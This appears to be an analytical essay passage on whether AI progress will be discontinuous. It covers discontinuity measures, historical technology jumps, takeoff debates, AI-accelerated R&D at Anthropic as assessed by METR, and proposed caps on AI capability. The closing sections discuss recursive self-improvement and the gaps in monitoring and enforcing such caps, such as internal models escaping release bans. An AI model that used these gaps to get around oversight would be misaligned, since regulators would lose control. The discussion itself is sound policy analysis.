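One of Seol's examples also counts against him. He describes a study of the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,510 transistors that ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Researchers found transistors that seemed specific to one game, but these did general work that the other games did not need. The chip ran all three games without any change to its structure because they differed only in their software.

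A language model with a chain of thought is likewise a general-purpose computer, so in principle it could imitate any of the modules Seol wants to build. The dispute is over whether training would ever lead it to do so. Evolution produced many specialised mechanisms without anyone understanding them, and training a larger network might do the same. But training might also stop producing new ones at some point, however many layers engineers add.

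Arrabal-Campos and colleagues trained small networks, with 4 to 6 million parameters, on problems worth either 1 or 8 points. The networks had to decide how long to work on each problem. Training did not teach them to spend more effort on the valuable ones, even with an almost perfect signal of each problem's value. When the researchers added an explicit rule that weighed the points against the effort required, the average score rose from 0.546 to 0.698. However, they had assigned the points at random, so nothing in a problem's content indicated its value. They did not test problems whose content indicates their value, which are common in real work.

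## Whether AI progress will be discontinuous

Small networks sometimes learn a skill suddenly, but AI systems as a whole could still improve smoothly. Forecasters who disagree about this often mean different things by a "jump", so they need a way to measure one.

### Measuring a jump in years

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence relevant to AI, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far beyond what the earlier trend predicted. The group measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

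AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is at least 100. It also calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record falls well outside any plausible continuation of it.

The researchers examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to book production. Twenty had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. On average, about one new record in 70 was a large robust discontinuity. The researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps, so these figures are more like an upper limit than a typical rate. Neither of the two AI trends, AlexNet's results in image recognition and the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, had a discontinuity of even ten years, although AlexNet had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

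Growth can be extremely fast without being discontinuous. A capacity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and about a billionfold in ten years. For AI Impacts to count a single advance as even a moderate discontinuity, it would have to provide those ten years of growth at once. An advance that multiplied the capacity by 64 overnight would put it only two years ahead of the trend. The definition therefore suits slow trends, such as the size of ships, better than fast ones. A government that needs a year to pass a law could be unprepared for a jump far too small for AI Impacts to count.

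### Where past jumps came from

Steady improvement in one measure can cause a jump in another. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown flew non-stop across the Atlantic in 1919, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that the speed record for crossing the ocean jumped because planes gained enough range to make the trip, not because they suddenly became faster. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which liners reached around 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But no plane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until sixteen years later, so the first crossing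 added sixteen years of improvement in speed to the record at once.

Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to succeed was bound to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that someone who watched rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted this, so a discontinuity need not be a surprise.

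Other jumps marked the start of a faster trend. In 1987 a new material broke the temperature record for superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance. An increase that large would have taken 140 years at the old rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before the jump.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The SS *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. This put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend fitted to British warships. But the warships' growth rate had been rising, and on a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. It apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, so its size did not make it much of an advance in shipping.

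### From larger systems to a sudden jump

The argument that enlarging AI systems will cause a sudden jump depends on four claims:

- Developers will keep expanding AI systems.
- The growing systems will cross thresholds that matter, beyond which they can do important work that smaller systems could not.
- The growth will arrive in large steps.
- Many of the thresholds lie close together.

Expansion could slow because of its cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the cost of a $1 billion training run grew at that rate for ten years, it would reach about $9.5 trillion. Developers could also run short of good training data, although models can now produce some by attempting tasks and learning from the results.

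Continued expansion might also stop producing new abilities. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws have predicted the benefits of more computation well over limited ranges, but that these benefits eventually level off and simple laws sometimes break down. Because they don't assume that scaling will be enough, they treat a change of paradigm as a separate route to superintelligence.

Important thresholds may be rare. Von Neumann's limit on unreliable parts and the minimum of three layers that small networks needed to learn a general method of addition are both real thresholds. But extra capacity more often reduces the resources or time a task takes. That matters a great deal when it makes an infeasible task feasible, and much less when people could already get the same result another way.

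Whether growth arrives in large steps depends partly on companies' release schedules. If capacity doubles every four months, a company that releases one model a year delivers it in eightfold steps, while one that updates its model weekly delivers it almost smoothly. A company that withholds its best models for a year can also surprise the public with an eightfold jump that its own staff saw happen gradually.

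Whether AI progress is discontinuous may depend mostly on how far apart the capacity thresholds for different abilities are. Suppose capacity doubles every four months and ten important abilities each need a different amount of it. If the most demanding ability needs 1,000 times as much capacity as the least demanding, AI systems will acquire the ten over about 40 months, because a 1,000-fold increase takes about ten doublings. If it needs only twice as much, they will acquire all ten within four months, and a single yearly release could introduce them all.

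The thresholds seem to be spread out, since today's models are much better at coding than at work that requires judgement. In one of METR's new tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. However, one missing capacity could still be holding models back in many kinds of work. If most jobs require a worker to learn from last month's mistakes, a system that gained this ability might become useful in many jobs at about the same time.

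### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Byrnes

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how much more intelligent a mind becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom sets off fewer than one other on average and grows if it sets off more than one.

Suppose an AI's first improvement helps it find further improvements worth k times as much, which lead to others worth k times as much again, and so on. If k is below 1, the total gain is the first improvement multiplied by:

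1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total improvement is twice the first improvement if k is 0.5 and ten times the first if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the gains in this simple model never stop. A slightly better researcher could therefore make an enormous difference if k was already close to 1.

But a self-sustaining process can still be slow. If k is 1.01 and each round of improvement takes three months, the gain per round takes about 17 years to double. Yudkowsky thinks the returns are probably high, partly because brains kept growing through millions of years of human evolution, which would be surprising if the benefits of larger brains had diminished rapidly. Brain size, culture and childhood all changed during human evolution, so we can't use it to estimate those returns precisely.

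Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for continuous progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expects that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. Many companies will be competing to build useful AI, so they are unlikely to leave a large and easy improvement undiscovered. He describes a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even this would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

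He also answers the comparison with apes. Evolution was not selecting animals for their ability at science and technology, so it could easily miss a change that made them much better at it. AI developers are always trying to make useful systems, and they will probably find such changes earlier and in smaller pieces.

Christiano's argument is strongest where many people are already working to improve the same thing. It is weaker if a slightly worse version of the technology has almost no effect. The first cars were less practical than horses for most purposes and barely reduced their use, but later cars replaced horses fairly quickly. An engineer could call the improvement of cars continuous, but a horse breeder might not have noticed it until it was too late to prepare.

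Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning methods might apply to AI, expects something like a discontinuity in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and expects the decisive advance to come from a more brain-like design, based on a fairly simple learning method that the human cortex uses but researchers have not yet worked out. Early versions would seem unimpressive beside language models. But Byrnes thinks that once the design did anything impressive, making it superintelligent might take very little further work, perhaps no more than a few dozen person-years. The design might also need much less computing power than current models.

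This would resemble the first transatlantic flight, with a new technology improving unnoticed until it overtook an old one. Even if Byrnes is right, the jump would come from a redesign, so it would not show that enlarging today's systems produces one. The main doubt about his forecast is whether such a simple method exists. The brain learns from far less text than language models do, which suggests it does something better. But the advantage could come from many separate features that evolution accumulated, and engineers would then probably have to rediscover them one at a time.

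### The record of Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, using Ho and colleagues' method. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The rate has since been steady, with the score rising 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

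The rise from GPT-4 to Astra was a clear acceleration but nowhere near a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. Scores rose 41 points in three and a half years, which would have taken about five years at the earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A ten-year discontinuity would have required about 80 extra points at once.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether reasoning models explain the change. The researchers compared eight types of curve, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to data on the earlier models, checked how well it predicted models released over the next six months, and then repeated the test with one more model included.

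They did this for four measures. Three of them, the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these three best (with time horizons on a logarithmic scale). Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions.

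The arrival of reasoning models only roughly matches the timing of the change. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the April date that Epoch AI estimated. An estimate based on a handful of record-setting models could easily be wrong by that much. Several other changes happened at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation while models answered questions. Epoch AI therefore uses "reasoning" as a convenient label for a group of changes, and its data can't isolate one cause.

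Reasoning models are probably the best recent example of a technical change that raised both performance and the rate of progress, as the new superconductors did. They are poor evidence that enlargement causes jumps, because developers can train a model to reason without changing its size. The gains were also concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers and training can reward the correct ones.

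Claude Mythos Preview is a smaller, more recent candidate for a discontinuity. The title of *Over eight months of progress in two* gives an estimate of the jump, which would make the discontinuity about six months. Anthropic attributed the improvement to human work but gave no details. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the unreleased models show that progress has accelerated, though someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that it jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

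### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could also cause a jump by accelerating its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. AI systems would have to do enough useful research that each improvement brought the next one sooner, but no mind would have to reach a threshold size. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR in July 2026, discuss a model of whether such feedback could sustain itself.

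The outcome depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of their efficiency doubles the amount of research they can do. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling of efficiency takes the same time, and growth is exponential. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows even though AI does all the work. If r is 2, each takes about 71% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of four months, efficiency would then grow a thousandfold in about 13 months, compared with 40 months if r were 1.

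In this last case, the next twenty doublings would take about 13 days. No real system could keep to that schedule, since experiments and training runs take time. Genewein and colleagues expect such obstacles to bend the curve into an S shape, but they say nobody knows how far AI could go before progress levels off. If progress continued to accelerate, they think society could change in a series of large steps, as one field of science and technology after another advanced, rather than in a single step when AI reaches human level.

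The best public evidence about feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over about 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

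At a rate of 1.9, Anthropic gains roughly one extra year on the old trend for every year the rate lasts. Getting ten years ahead would take about eleven years, and the progress would still be fast growth with no single jump. The result matters more as a sign that feedback has begun. Most forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration.

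In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Progress has not sped up nearly as much, possibly because some of the work can't be hurried. If half the time needed to improve a model goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half goes on experiments that AI can't speed up, overall progress is about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI reduced the time for the first half to zero, progress would only be twice as fast. However, METR says it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. The employees may have overestimated their productivity, and they did not have this model for most of the period since October 2025.

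Outsiders can check little of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other companies go faster. He also says METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings and that the doubling applied to well-specified tasks.

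In an earlier public experiment, AI agents did less impressive research. The experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, they have made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements averaging about 4% each. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1% of speed. When METR gave AI agents up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 increased training speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no improvements that held up when checked.

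The experiment doesn't refute the later assessment, because the agents started from an already highly optimised record, which left them few easy gains, and none of the six models METR tested was one of Anthropic's unreleased models. The record's history also shows how research can produce a huge gain through many small ones.

### Naam, Smith and Williams

A rapid rise in test scores could slow for reasons that have nothing to do with the limits of intelligence. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The reason is that developers had been using only a little of their computation for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount very quickly. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the total, a developer can multiply it by 50 while raising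 total computation by only about half. Once it takes half, multiplying it by 50 would require about 25 times as much computation overall.

By November 2026, the slowdown had not clearly arrived. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites METR's latest figures, in which horizons have doubled every three to four months since 2024. But an average over such a long period could hide a recent change, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their update that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

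In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks are misleading because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He finds that at both Google and OpenAI, AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than popular forecasts imply. Noah Smith, the economics writer behind Noahpinion, also noted that employment and daily life had changed little while AI was solving open problems in mathematics.

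The philosopher Dan Williams sympathises with such doubts but thinks they prove less than many sceptics suppose. He describes three common predictions: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will soon transform the world. He thinks the strongest objections concern only how fast and how far these changes will go, not their direction, and that none is conclusive.

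Williams also points to the sceptics' forecasting record. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent past results gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Williams reports that others have independently verified it. These successes are very strong evidence that AI can reach the highest levels of mathematics, but mathematics is unusually easy to check, so they are weaker evidence about the messy work that concerns Naam.

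Slow progress in ordinary work today could be followed by either gradual or sudden change. Planes contributed nothing to transatlantic travel for sixteen years and then immediately set the record. If most jobs require a level of reliability just above what AI now has, its economic effect could grow very quickly once AI reaches that level. If each job has its own difficult requirements, the effect will probably spread over many years. Naam's type of evidence is the best way to tell in advance which will happen, because measures of real work would start to rise before most jobs changed.

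### A cap on capability

Some people in the AI industry want to prevent a jump by limiting how capable a system may become. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reports that several speakers raised this idea in October 2026 at The Curve, a Berkeley conference for AI executives, officials and researchers. Session rules prevented him from naming the speakers, who gave few details.

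Newton lists several possible limits. Governments or companies could restrict the use of the best models for AI research, the computing power available to a system, or the number of copies of itself it may run. They could also bar companies from releasing models above some level of ability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has separately called for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

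Each of these limits would leave a gap. A limit on computing power would restrict expansion more than refinement, because better algorithms would keep getting more out of the same hardware. A ban on releases would not stop a company from using a more capable model internally, which is where METR found the acceleration. A limit on test scores would have to specify the harness, the software around the model, because Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another.

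A cap also needs a margin for error. If dangerous abilities appear at a thousand times the permitted capacity and capacity doubles every four months, regulators who miss a violation have about 40 months to correct the mistake. If the abilities appear at twice the permitted capacity, regulators have only four. Regulators would also have to notice when a model had exceeded the cap. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months later.

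Enforcing such a cap would be harder still. Newton writes that no single company or country could impose one, that the means to enforce it don't exist yet, and that the current US government actively opposes such restrictions.
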